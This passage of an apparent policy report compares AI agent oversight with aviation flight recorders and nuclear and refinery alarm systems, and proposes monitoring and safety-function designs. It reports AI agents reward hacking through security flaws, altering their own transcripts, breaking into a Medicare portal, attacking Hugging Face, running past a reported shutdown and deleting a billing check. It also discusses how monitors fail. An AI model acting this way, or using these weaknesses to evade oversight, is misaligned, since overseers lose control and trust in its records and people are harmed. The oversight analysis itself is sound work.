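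To answer these questions, METR asks for four kinds of access:

- the models involved, so that investigators can run them in similar situations and see whether the behaviour recurs
- complete transcripts, or the computing environments needed to reconstruct events
- interviews with staff
- the ability to search training data with AI classifiers, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training

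For the deepest investigations, METR would also like companies to run ablation tests, in which they remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. These tests could provide much stronger evidence about causes than a transcript, but they require repeating at least some of the training.

The Hugging Face case supports the request for training data. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when their proper tools failed. In one example that The Next Web describes, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program used a security flaw to read the original, copied the answer and received a reward for completing the task. The transcripts from July could show that agents looked for such shortcuts, but investigators had to examine the earlier training to find out why.

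METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Its proposal still depends on someone noticing an incident. If the Medicare breach had stayed hidden among OpenAI's records, nobody would have called in investigators.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator doesn't have to wait for an incident. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for slower development and pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly pledged the same, including access like an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's conditions for such evaluators: expertise, financial and operational independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. This access includes information about how the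 company trained its models and how its safeguards work.

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. By October 8, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened.

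On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval.

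OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The terms differ greatly from METR's terms at Anthropic.

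| Evaluator and company | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems and conversations with staff; no customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories; METR can dispute them publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
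| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour; OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, for six weeks | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

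Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to Slack, where employees discuss their work, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That check may be a resident outsider's most important task. Someone who could read internal discussions in late May might have found out whether anyone had passed on the news that agents were going online, which an evaluator of test quality would have had no reason to look into.

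Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an evaluator's team. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledges that the work with METR is narrower in scope than METR proposed. OpenAI describes its agreements with evaluators as a first phase and plans to give Transluce broader access in early 2027.

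How much evaluators learn from staff depends on whether employees feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious. Under its terms, Apollo can report what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

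Money can also weaken independence. Anthropic directly pays its first announced embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that other evaluators have published an open letter against such commercial ties. METR is in a stronger position because it accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing on their models. It had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. However, METR can still work inside a company only as long as the company allows it.

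### How much has to stay secret

AI companies have good reasons not to share all their telemetry. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Transcripts may contain customers' private data. According to Reuters, the companies also fear evaluators could take secrets to rivals, so they have discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring them from working at two companies at once.

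Outsiders who hold secrets can become targets for attackers. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Still, an organisation that stored several companies' unreleased models or full transcripts would attract more determined attackers.

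Regulators may also lack the staff to use a stream of telemetry. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes a plan by California's Attorney General, announced only in late 2025, to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Services Australia took a day and a half to notice a single email. If either office received millions of transcripts, most would go unread, and thieves would have another place to steal them from. Sparse reports with short deadlines suit such overseers better.

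These arguments count more against copying telemetry to outside organisations than against letting a few people examine it on the company's premises. In a pilot from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its internal monitoring. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the premises. Technical methods can reduce the risk further. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on evaluations in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", so the evaluator can also keep secrets from the company.

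After the pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Anthropic's terms for METR are much better in this respect. If METR can say that a redaction was unjustified and removed important evidence, readers know to be less confident in the published conclusion without learning what was redacted.

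A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. One example is model architecture, which METR cannot see at Anthropic. OpenAI found in its research on monitorability that some changes in architecture let a model do more without writing out its reasoning. An evaluator who cannot learn about such a change can still measure its effects, but may not know what to test for or whether the next model will be worse. A company could let one or two evaluators see the relevant details and publish only their judgement of the effect on monitoring.

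### What continuing access adds

An outsider with continuing access can choose which records to examine, which makes it harder for a company to leave out something important, whether deliberately or by mistake. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, learned that agents had altered their own records only after OpenAI gave them a larger set of transcripts. A carefully written periodic report could omit such a fact just as easily, and no reader would know to ask about it.

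Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, expects Anthropic's six researchers, who get as much material as an employee, to spend most of their time just keeping up. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Krell argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that this comparison counts against the arrangement, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established practice.

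He is right that the evaluators can't read everything. Six people reading full time could get through about eight transcripts a day of the billing run's length, while OpenAI's March figures imply at least 65,000 runs a day by its internal coding agents alone. But the evaluators can test the company's monitors rather than replace them. They can check whether the monitors cover the most dangerous work, plant test cases to see whether alarms reach a person, and follow a few alarms from start to finish. In June, they might have asked why a test in which agents were supposed to work alone was still running after responders had found a message board.

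To intervene during a test, evaluators need to see alarms within hours and know whom to call. The published descriptions of the agreements concentrate on access and publication. They mention no power for evaluators to stop a test and no deadline for the company to answer an evaluator's warning. An evaluator who had seen the June alert could have objected to continuing the test, but someone at OpenAI would still have had to agree to stop.

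## Flight recorders, routine flight data review and aircraft tracking

Six evaluators inside an AI company can't read everything its agents produce, and aviation's overseers don't try to read everything either. An airliner stores a detailed record of each flight, and the airline reviews a copy days or weeks later. Little data reaches the ground during the flight.

| System | What it stores or sends | When people read it | Main purpose |
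|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-protected recorders | Dozens of flight parameters, and cockpit sound | After an accident or serious incident | Finding causes |
| Flight data monitoring | A copy of much the same flight data | Days or weeks after ordinary flights | Finding hazards before they cause an accident |
| Live reports | Position and short fault messages | During the flight | Locating the aircraft and preparing repairs |

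### Two recorders built to survive a crash

The current US rule, eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, requires large US airliners built after August 19, 2002 to record 88 parameters. These include altitude, airspeed, the thrust of each engine, rudder position and the force pilots apply to the controls. The recorder must run from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll and keep the last 25 hours of data. The airline must document how each recorded value corresponds to the real measurement, so that investigators can convert the numbers into degrees or knots.

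The list used to be much shorter. In 1987 the US regulator, the FAA, required 6, 11 or 17 parameters on certain airliners, depending on the aircraft's age. The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) explains that two Boeing 737 accidents in the 1990s prompted investigators to ask for more. They suspected the rudder, but neither aircraft's recorder had stored the rudder's movements. Newer 737s must now record three extra parameters about the rudder system.

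A second recorder stores the sounds of the cockpit, including the pilots' conversation, radio calls, warnings and engine noise. The first models, in 1966, kept 30 minutes. Later ones kept the most recent two hours, which was often not enough. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious this was, the recorder had recorded over the pilots' conversation. US investigators have listed at least 28 cases since 2003 in which they lost recordings this way.

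Under the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), new aircraft must keep 25 hours of cockpit audio. The requirement already covers airliners built after May 16, 2025, and a separate law gives airlines until May 2030 to refit older ones. Smaller aircraft have later deadlines. Europe has required 25 hours on new large aircraft since 2021. For a new aircraft, a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour model. The FAA estimates that replacing the recorders in the existing US fleet would cost roughly $580 million for equipment alone.

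Pilots' unions objected that employers or prosecutors could misuse the longer recordings. Some commenters also feared that crews would censor themselves and so communicate less well in flight. The FAA replied that its rules forbid it to use the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences. But the FAA has no control over what an airline does with a recording once the recorder is returned to the airline.

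### Learning from flights that landed safely

Crashes are too rare to reveal every hazard, so airlines also examine ordinary flights. In flight data monitoring, software checks each flight's data against set limits and flags breaches, such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet a minute close to the ground. One fast approach may mean little, but if many crews approach the same airport too fast, the cause may be how controllers direct them, which no single pilot could discover.

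The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, has required routine flight data review programmes since 2005 for airline aircraft above 27 tonnes. Its standard and European law both require that the programmes not be punitive. In the United States the programmes are voluntary, and section 13.401 of the federal aviation regulations bars the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from using data from an approved programme to penalise an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. FAA guidance recommends that only a "gatekeeper", normally a member of the pilots' union, be able to identify the crew of a flagged flight. The gatekeeper can then ask the pilots what happened without giving their names to managers.

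Pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. When flight data shows that a crew approached too fast, for example, the pilots can explain in a voluntary report that they misheard an instruction.

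These systems help only if someone acts on what they find. Before Air France flight 447 crashed on June 1, 2009, ice had blocked the speed sensors on other Airbus aircraft. The European regulator had studied these cases and decided not to require new sensors. Airbus and Air France had chosen to replace them anyway, and the first aircraft received its new sensors two days before the crash. France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, found that crews had repeatedly failed to follow the procedure for lost airspeed, and that nobody had identified and corrected this. The BEA's *Final Report* (2012) lists these failures to learn among the factors behind the accident.

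### Twenty-four messages from Air France 447

Flight 447 was carrying 228 people from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its airspeed readings failed over the Atlantic at 2:10 UTC. The autopilot disconnected, the crew lost control, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later. It was out of radar range, but an automatic system was sending its position every ten minutes and reporting faults to the airline's maintenance staff as they occurred.

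The aircraft sent its last position at about 2:10 and then 24 maintenance messages, 14 of them in the first minute, according to BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A330 registered F-GZCP operated by Air France*. The messages were at least five or six seconds apart, which BEA says the limits of the satellite link may explain. These few lines of text were enough for investigators to announce within five days that the aircraft's speed readings had disagreed.

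The messages also reduced the search area, because they indicated that the aircraft had flown for no more than about five minutes after its last reported position. It therefore had to be within 40 nautical miles of that position, a circle of 17,000 square kilometres. With only the ten-minute position reports, the searchers would have had to allow for twice the distance and four times the area. Even so, the wreck lay 3,900 metres down in rough terrain, and searchers did not find it until April 2011. The estimates in BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012) add up to about €111 million for the search and recovery.

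Underwater robots recovered the recorders 23 months after the crash. The recordings showed that one pilot had pulled the nose up until the wings no longer produced enough lift, a condition called a stall. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The fault messages had identified the failure that started the emergency but contained almost nothing about how the crew responded.

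The recorders stored the readings on the left pilot's display but not those on the right, where the pilot flying the aircraft sat. BEA therefore asked for recorders to store data from both sides and for a camera facing the instruments.

Live data also did not speed up the rescue. Air France gave the last position to several French organisations, but some had no role in search and rescue and did not pass it on. The first emergency alerts went out about six hours after the crash.

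### Tracking after Malaysia Airlines 370

On March 8, 2014, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 with 239 people on board disappeared on a flight from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing. Its transponder and automatic reports stopped within an hour of take-off, but its satellite terminal kept responding to brief automatic signals for several more hours. Investigators used the timing of those responses to estimate where the aircraft had gone. The official underwater search covered 120,000 square kilometres without finding the aircraft.

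ICAO responded with two standards in Annex 6, its rules for operating aircraft. Since November 2018, airlines have had to track large passenger aircraft at least every 15 minutes over oceans where air traffic control doesn't already receive positions that often. The second standard requires an aircraft in distress to automatically transmit, at least once a minute, enough information to locate it. After two postponements, this has applied since January 1, 2025, but only to aircraft above 27 tonnes that received their first airworthiness certificate in 2024 or later, so most of the fleet is exempt.

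The 15-minute rule would not have helped to find Air France 447, which already reported its position more often. At that aircraft's cruising speed, a 15-minute gap between reports leaves a search area of about 155,000 square kilometres, while a one-minute gap leaves about 700. The area grows with the square of the gap, so frequent reports are most valuable in the last minutes of a flight.

Aircraft already carried emergency beacons that a crew could switch on, but BEA notes that crews almost never do so before a crash, because they are busy trying to save the aircraft. Automatic distress tracking avoids this problem by detecting conditions such as an extreme bank angle or a total loss of thrust. BEA's working group found that a few flight parameters were enough to detect emergencies reliably with few false alarms, and that triggered transmission could locate a wreck to within 5 kilometres.

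### Why aircraft don't stream everything

A satellite link could carry the whole flight data record. ITU's *Avionics and Aviation Communications Systems* (2016), from the UN's telecommunications agency, estimates the rates for one aircraft:

| Data sent | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Position only | 72 |
| Flight data to a common 1995 standard | 768 |
| Flight data to a common 2015 standard | 12,300 |

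Older satellite links carried between 600 and 10,500 bits per second, too slow for the newest recorders. By 2016, other links carried 432,000 or even several million bits per second. Streaming full flight data from 10,000 aircraft at once would have taken about 117 million bits per second in total, roughly the speed of a good home internet connection. Capacity was therefore no longer an obstacle for the industry as a whole, though it still was for aircraft with old equipment.

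Cost and doubtful usefulness remain objections to transmitting flight data live. An airline would pay for equipment and satellite time on every flight, although searchers nearly always recover the recorders after a crash. AVweb's *Time For Satellite Tracking For Oceanic Airliners?* cites experts who consider live transmission a poor safety investment for this reason, and suggests that cheaper maintenance is a better reason to adopt it. In Via Satellite's *On the Slow Evolution of Aircraft Data Streaming* (2017), an industry speaker named Pemberton says that "99.9 percent of the data just says 'everything's OK'".

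It is also unclear how anyone on the ground would use the data during a flight. An engineer watching Air France 447 would have had less than four and a half minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and reach the crew in an area with poor radio contact. The pilots did not respond to the stall warning they already had in the cockpit. Live data would be more useful in a slow emergency, such as a fuel leak, where advice could arrive in time.

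Transmitting flight data only when the aircraft detects an emergency avoids most of the cost of sending it continuously. ITU calculates that an aircraft with a link of 432,000 bits per second could send about two hours of full flight data if it detected the emergency five minutes before the end of the flight. Investigators would have much of the record even if nobody found the wreck. The trigger could miss a sudden explosion, so the aircraft still needs its recorders.

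### Black boxes for robots and AI

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. It would continuously store what the machine sensed and did, along with relevant information about its internal state. If a care robot knocked someone over, an investigator could then find out whether the robot had failed to detect the person or had detected them and chosen a bad route. Winfield and Jirotka argued that without such a record nobody could properly establish who was responsible.

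*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) proposes that independent auditors check a highly automated system's risk assessment before its release, its audit trail during operation, and its compliance with local law. The auditors could examine the trail without waiting for an accident, just as airlines review data from routine flights.

Others have turned the idea into designs. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published a draft open standard for social robots in 2022, which covers sensor data, movements and control decisions. In *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents*, Fernández-Becerra and colleagues (2024) built a black box for mobile robots and tested it in three navigation scenarios. It stores records in a blockchain, which makes later changes detectable but doesn't ensure that the entries were accurate when the robot wrote them. A language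 model explains the stored events in plain language, but its explanations could be wrong, so an investigator would still need the original data.

### What AI overseers could copy

The protected record is the easiest part of aviation's system to copy. An agent's records have to be protected from the agent rather than from fire and seawater, because agents at OpenAI altered some of their own transcripts. The records also have to last much longer than a flight recorder's 25 hours, because OpenAI took 54 days to notice that its agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal.

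A fixed list of parameters would stop each company from deciding what its traces omit. For agents, the list could include the model version, instructions, permissions, human approvals, and every tool call with the result the model received. The chain of thought would correspond roughly to the cockpit voice recording, because both may reveal observations or intentions but can leave out the most important thing. Storage is not an obstacle, since the text of the billing run averages about 1,700 bits per second, a seventh of the rate for a modern flight data recorder.

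AI companies could also review near misses as airlines do, by counting events across all runs, such as blocked attempts to leave a sandbox. The count might show that one kind of task or one tool causes most of them. Someone then needs the authority to fix the cause and a deadline for doing it, as the case of the speed sensors showed.

Independent investigation is harder to copy because it depends on law as well as technology. BEA investigates only to improve safety, and courts decide separately who is to blame. The separation isn't perfect. In 2011 a book printed part of the Air France 447 cockpit transcript, including personal conversations, and BEA condemned this as a breach of European law. AI companies have less protection. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the company's own reports of losing control of agents, which may make other companies reluctant to count such events. But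 full immunity would let a company escape responsibility for negligence by reporting it. The American rule on flight data is a better model because it protects honest mistakes but not deliberate acts. AI regulators could protect engineers' reports in the same way while still holding companies liable for harm.

### Where the comparison fails

Because aircraft obey known physics, engineers can say in advance which speeds and angles are dangerous. A short list of numbers therefore describes most emergencies, and a simple trigger can detect them. Similar limits exist for the things an AI agent does that software can count, such as spending or attempts to use forbidden tools, but not for the agent's intentions.

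Regulators also have time to adapt their rules to aircraft. The FAA issued its 25-hour rule more than seven years after US investigators recommended it, but the recommendation still made sense because cockpits had changed little. An airline can work out once how recorded values correspond to real measurements, then use the result for every similarly equipped aircraft of the same type. With AI, a new model can require a new check within months. GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought were shorter and less informative than its predecessor's, so a list of required records that suited the earlier model might have left out evidence about Astra. Regulators could keep the core of the list stable and require companies to test how much the records reveal about each new model.

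Unlike an altimeter, an AI agent may gain from leaving something out of its record. Instruments outside the agent's control avoid that problem, but they can all fail together. Air France 447 had three sources of airspeed, and ice probably disabled all of them at once because they used the same kind of sensor. The stall warning also stopped while the aircraft was still stalling, because the computers rejected the readings that triggered it when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. A monitor that stops alerting when it can't read its input could mislead an AI company's security team in the same way, so it should raise an alarm when it loses data.

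## Alarm floods and emergency data links in nuclear plants and refineries

Operators of nuclear plants and refineries have faced so many alarms at once that they could not pick out the important ones, whereas the pilots of Air France 447 failed to respond to a single stall warning. After alarm floods in accidents in 1979 and 1994, both industries tried to show operators less during an emergency. The 1979 accident also prompted the US nuclear regulator to build a data link to monitor plants from off site.

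### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and part of the core melted.

A light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators overlooked other signs of a leak. They also saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the system's pressure. It was rising because water was flowing out through the valve at the top of the tank, but the operators thought the whole system was too full. They cut the emergency water supply,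 which had started automatically, from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the supply alone, even with the valve stuck open.

They made a similar mistake with a second water supply. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noticed that the emergency feedwater pumps were running. But a valve on each of the two lines was closed, so no water was getting through, and the operators took eight minutes to discover this. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed the valves were closed.

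In the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, more than 100 alarms went off, and the President's Commission found that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. The alarm printer fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed, which lost part of the record. Several instruments went off their scales because they were not designed to follow an accident. Operators also had little reason to react to one more alarm, because so many were lit even on ordinary days. A shift supervisor told the Commission that there had never been fewer than 52.

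The plant's designers had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. After an incident in April 1978, an operator complained to his superiors about the control room, but the company that ran the plant did nothing.

Investigators had better information about the accident than the operators had during it. The reactor's manufacturer had installed a data recorder for the plant's start-up and never removed it, and the recorder preserved a large amount of data from the accident. The regulator did not require plants to have one.

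### 275 alarms in eleven minutes

On July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff kept one unit running, and about five hours later it released some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that the two operators had received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, which is 25 a minute, or one for each operator about every five seconds.

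As at Three Mile Island, the operators had false information about a valve. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the causes a control valve that was shut when the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel it could not leave. The control room screens also lacked an overview of the process that would have made it easier to compare the flow into the unit with the flow out. The alarms were only part of the problem, since HSE also criticised attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

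Many of the alarms in an alarm flood may be true, unlike the false alarms that a monitor raises about harmless runs. A blocked vessel can raise the level, pressure and temperature in several connected vessels, each with its own alarms. Operators then receive dozens of correct messages about one fault, and the message that identifies the fault may be somewhere in the middle.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

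Two standards now set targets for the number of alarms, based on what one operator can handle. EEMUA 191, first published in 1999, is a guide from a British association of companies that own industrial plants. ISA-18.2, first published in 2009, is an American standard from the International Society of Automation.

| Situation | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, on average | Fewer than one alarm in ten minutes | About one in ten minutes; about two is the most an operator can manage |
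| After a major upset | No more than ten in the first ten minutes | More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood, which should occupy less than about 1% of the time |

At Milford Haven each operator faced alarms at a rate of 125 in ten minutes, more than twelve times the limit for an upset.

To meet the targets, a plant reviews its alarms one at a time. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm must indicate something that needs a timely response from the operator. If nobody can say what the operator should do about a signal, the plant can record it without sounding an alarm. Engineers can also set the system to silence alarms that follow predictably from a known state, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that somebody has deliberately switched off. Assigning priorities also helps, as long as few alarms have the highest priority (ISA-18.2 suggests about 5%).

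The targets are recommendations, and a plant can meet them by deleting alarms that matter. Silencing the alarms expected in a known plant state is also risky when the plant is not in the state the engineers assumed.

### A display built around five functions

After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to add a safety parameter display to the control room. The display condenses thousands of readings into a small set that shows whether the plant's five main safety functions are being maintained. The NRC groups the readings it receives in an emergency by much the same functions. The examples below come from the NRC's list of these readings for pressurized-water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island.

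| Safety function | What the operators need to know | Examples of readings |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity control | Is the nuclear reaction under control? | Reactor power, measured over three ranges |
| Core cooling | Is enough heat leaving the fuel? | Water level in the reactor, highest temperature at the core exit, subcooling margin |
| Integrity of the cooling system | Is water escaping? | System pressure, pressurizer level, water level in the containment sump |
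| Radioactivity control | Is radioactive material getting out? | Radioactivity of released gases and liquids |
| Containment conditions | Will the building around the reactor hold? | Pressure, temperature, hydrogen concentration |

The subcooling margin shows how much a well-chosen reading can do. It measures how far the cooling water is from boiling:

subcooling margin = boiling temperature at the current pressure − highest temperature at the core exit

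Suppose the hottest water in the reactor is at 580°F. At a normal pressure of about 2,200 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 650°F, so the margin to boiling is 70 degrees. If a leak reduces the pressure to 1,000 pounds per square inch, the boiling point drops to about 545°F and the water starts to boil. Operators at Three Mile Island had pressure and temperature readings but concentrated on the pressurizer level, which misled them. A falling margin would have warned them that the core was in danger even if they did not know which valve had failed.

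An alarm for each component helps only if somebody has anticipated that component's failure and the operator can find the alarm. A reading of core cooling responds to any failure that stops the core from cooling, which is the main advantage of organising a display by function. The reading does not identify the cause, so operators still need the detailed instruments to make repairs.

### Inspectors inside the plant

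The NRC also typically has two resident inspectors at each plant, and other inspectors visit through the year to check that valves close, pumps work and electrical equipment can supply power. An NRC employee quoted in *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) says that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", including some significant safety problems.

Federal rules require a nuclear plant to give resident inspectors the same immediate access as its regular employees, and forbid staff to announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. The plant can't withdraw this access over a finding it dislikes, whereas evaluators embedded at AI companies have access by agreement with the company.

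The regulator itself can still reduce inspections. Nilsen reports that an internal NRC document from early 2026 proposed cutting total annual inspection hours by 40%. Officials said resident inspectors would not be affected.

### A data link that opens in an emergency

During the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC received data by voice over the telephone. The NRC's 2022 guide to the replacement data link, *Emergency Response Data System*, says that reading out and checking numbers took too long, occupied valuable experts, and produced too many errors. A wrong number could lead experts to investigate a problem that did not exist, or lead the NRC to give outdated advice to the officials responsible for protecting the public.

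Before designing the new system, the NRC asked what its role in an accident should be and what information that role required. It decided that its main task was to check that the plant's operator recommended the right measures to protect people nearby, such as evacuation. For this it needed four kinds of data: the state of the core and its cooling system, conditions inside the containment building, the rate at which radioactivity was escaping, and the weather, which affects where the radioactivity would go and therefore who should be evacuated.

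The system was voluntary when the NRC described it to plant owners in a 1989 letter, *Emergency Response Data System*, but a 1991 rule made it compulsory. Pressurized-water reactors now send 30 kinds of reading and boiling-water reactors send 23. Under *Appendix E to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations and the NRC's guide, the link carries data only during emergencies, drills and tests, and the tests normally take place every three months.

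| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Recognise and declare an emergency | 15 minutes after the indications become available to the operators |
| Notify state and local authorities | 15 minutes after the declaration |
| Open the data link, if the emergency is an "alert" or worse | As soon as possible, and within an hour of the declaration |
| Send a new set of readings | Every 15 to 60 seconds |

An alert is the second-lowest of four emergency levels, above an "unusual event" and below a "site area emergency" and a "general emergency". Plants agree in advance with the authorities which instrument readings and other conditions correspond to each level, and the NRC approves the scheme. The regulation also prohibits operators from treating the 15 minutes as a grace period for fixing the problem to avoid declaring an emergency.

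The emergency data link needs very little capacity. The NRC's longest list for a pressurized-water reactor has 58 data points. Even if every point filled its fields to their full standard length, the link would carry about 1,100 bits a second, which is less than the rate for the text of the billing run.

The NRC also needs to know how to interpret the numbers. In the guide's example, a water tank that reads 0% still contains 245,000 gallons, more than half its capacity, because the gauge covers only the part of the tank in normal use. The NRC therefore keeps a file on each data point, with its units, its range, the levels that trigger alarms and what the instrument shows when it fails. Each value also arrives with a quality code, so the NRC's experts can tell a good reading from a suspect one.

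The link's greatest weakness is that only the plant can open it, and only after its staff have declared an emergency. At Three Mile Island, staff declared one almost three hours after the accident began, when the leak had already ended. A link with this rule would not have helped find the leak, because the people who had to open it had misread the plant's condition. Today's agreed levels and the 15-minute limit make such a delay less likely, but they still depend on staff believing their instruments.

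The rules may change. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes a 553-page proposal published in July 2026.

### Applying these methods to AI agents

Limits on alarm rates apply almost directly to AI monitoring, because they depend more on people than on machines. The 10,000 false alarms a month in the earlier example average 2.3 every ten minutes around the clock, which exceeds the manageable limit for one operator in ISA-18.2. An AI alarm can also take longer to investigate than a refinery alarm, so a security team may need a lower limit.

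AI agents can also cause alarm floods. If a monitor had raised a separate alarm for each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's security team would have received about 700 correct alarms about one event. A single alarm that hundreds of agents were using the same server to reach the internet would have been far more useful. But a rule to silence expected alarms would have been dangerous in this case, because it could have suppressed the June 27 warning as normal for a hacking test.

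An AI company could also adopt the emergency link, sending a public authority a few readings every minute after the company declares an emergency. The authority would first have to decide how to use the readings, as the NRC did. If its job is to warn potential victims, for example, it needs to know which outside systems the agents have reached and which credentials they hold. It can leave the chains of thought to the company's investigators.

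The wording of the nuclear deadline is also worth copying. The nuclear clock starts when the indications become available to the operators, so an alarm on the panel counts even if nobody has read it. The deadlines in the AI reporting laws start when someone becomes aware of an incident. Under the nuclear wording, an unopened alert in a security team's queue would start the clock. Such a rule might not have helped with the Medicare breach, because it is doubtful whether a transcript that no monitor has examined counts as an available indication.

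### Possible safety functions for an agent

There is no agreed list of safety functions for AI agents, but the incidents at OpenAI suggest five candidates. For each, a company needs to measure the result, but can easily end up with a signal that shows only that somebody gave a command, as the valve light did.

| Candidate function | Signal that shows only the command | Reading that shows the state |
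|---|---|---|
| Isolation: the agent reaches only the systems it should | The network setting is "offline" | A separate device sees no traffic leaving, and a test connection fails |
| Limited authority: the agent holds only the rights it needs | An administrator has cancelled a credential | An attempt to use the credential fails |
| Ability to stop: people can halt every copy | Someone has sent the stop command | No copy is running, according to the servers rather than the agent |
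| Intact records: overseers can trust the logs | Logging is switched on | Recent entries have reached a separate store and match the transcript |
| Fidelity to the task: the agent does what its user wants | The agent has received its instructions | No direct measurement exists; a monitor's verdict and checks of the finished work are partial substitutes |

The first four readings would have been useful in 2026. During the Hugging Face incident, for example, measurements of the state could have shown OpenAI that its agents were not offline and, later, that one version of the model was still running after the reported shutdown. None of these readings requires a monitor to interpret an agent's reasoning.

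Such a display would miss the problem with the billing agent that deletes the check for double charges. The agent has stayed on the right network and used only the rights it was given, it would stop if told to, and its records are accurate. Four of the five functions hold while customers pay twice, and there is no instrument for the fifth, the only one that could reveal the problem.

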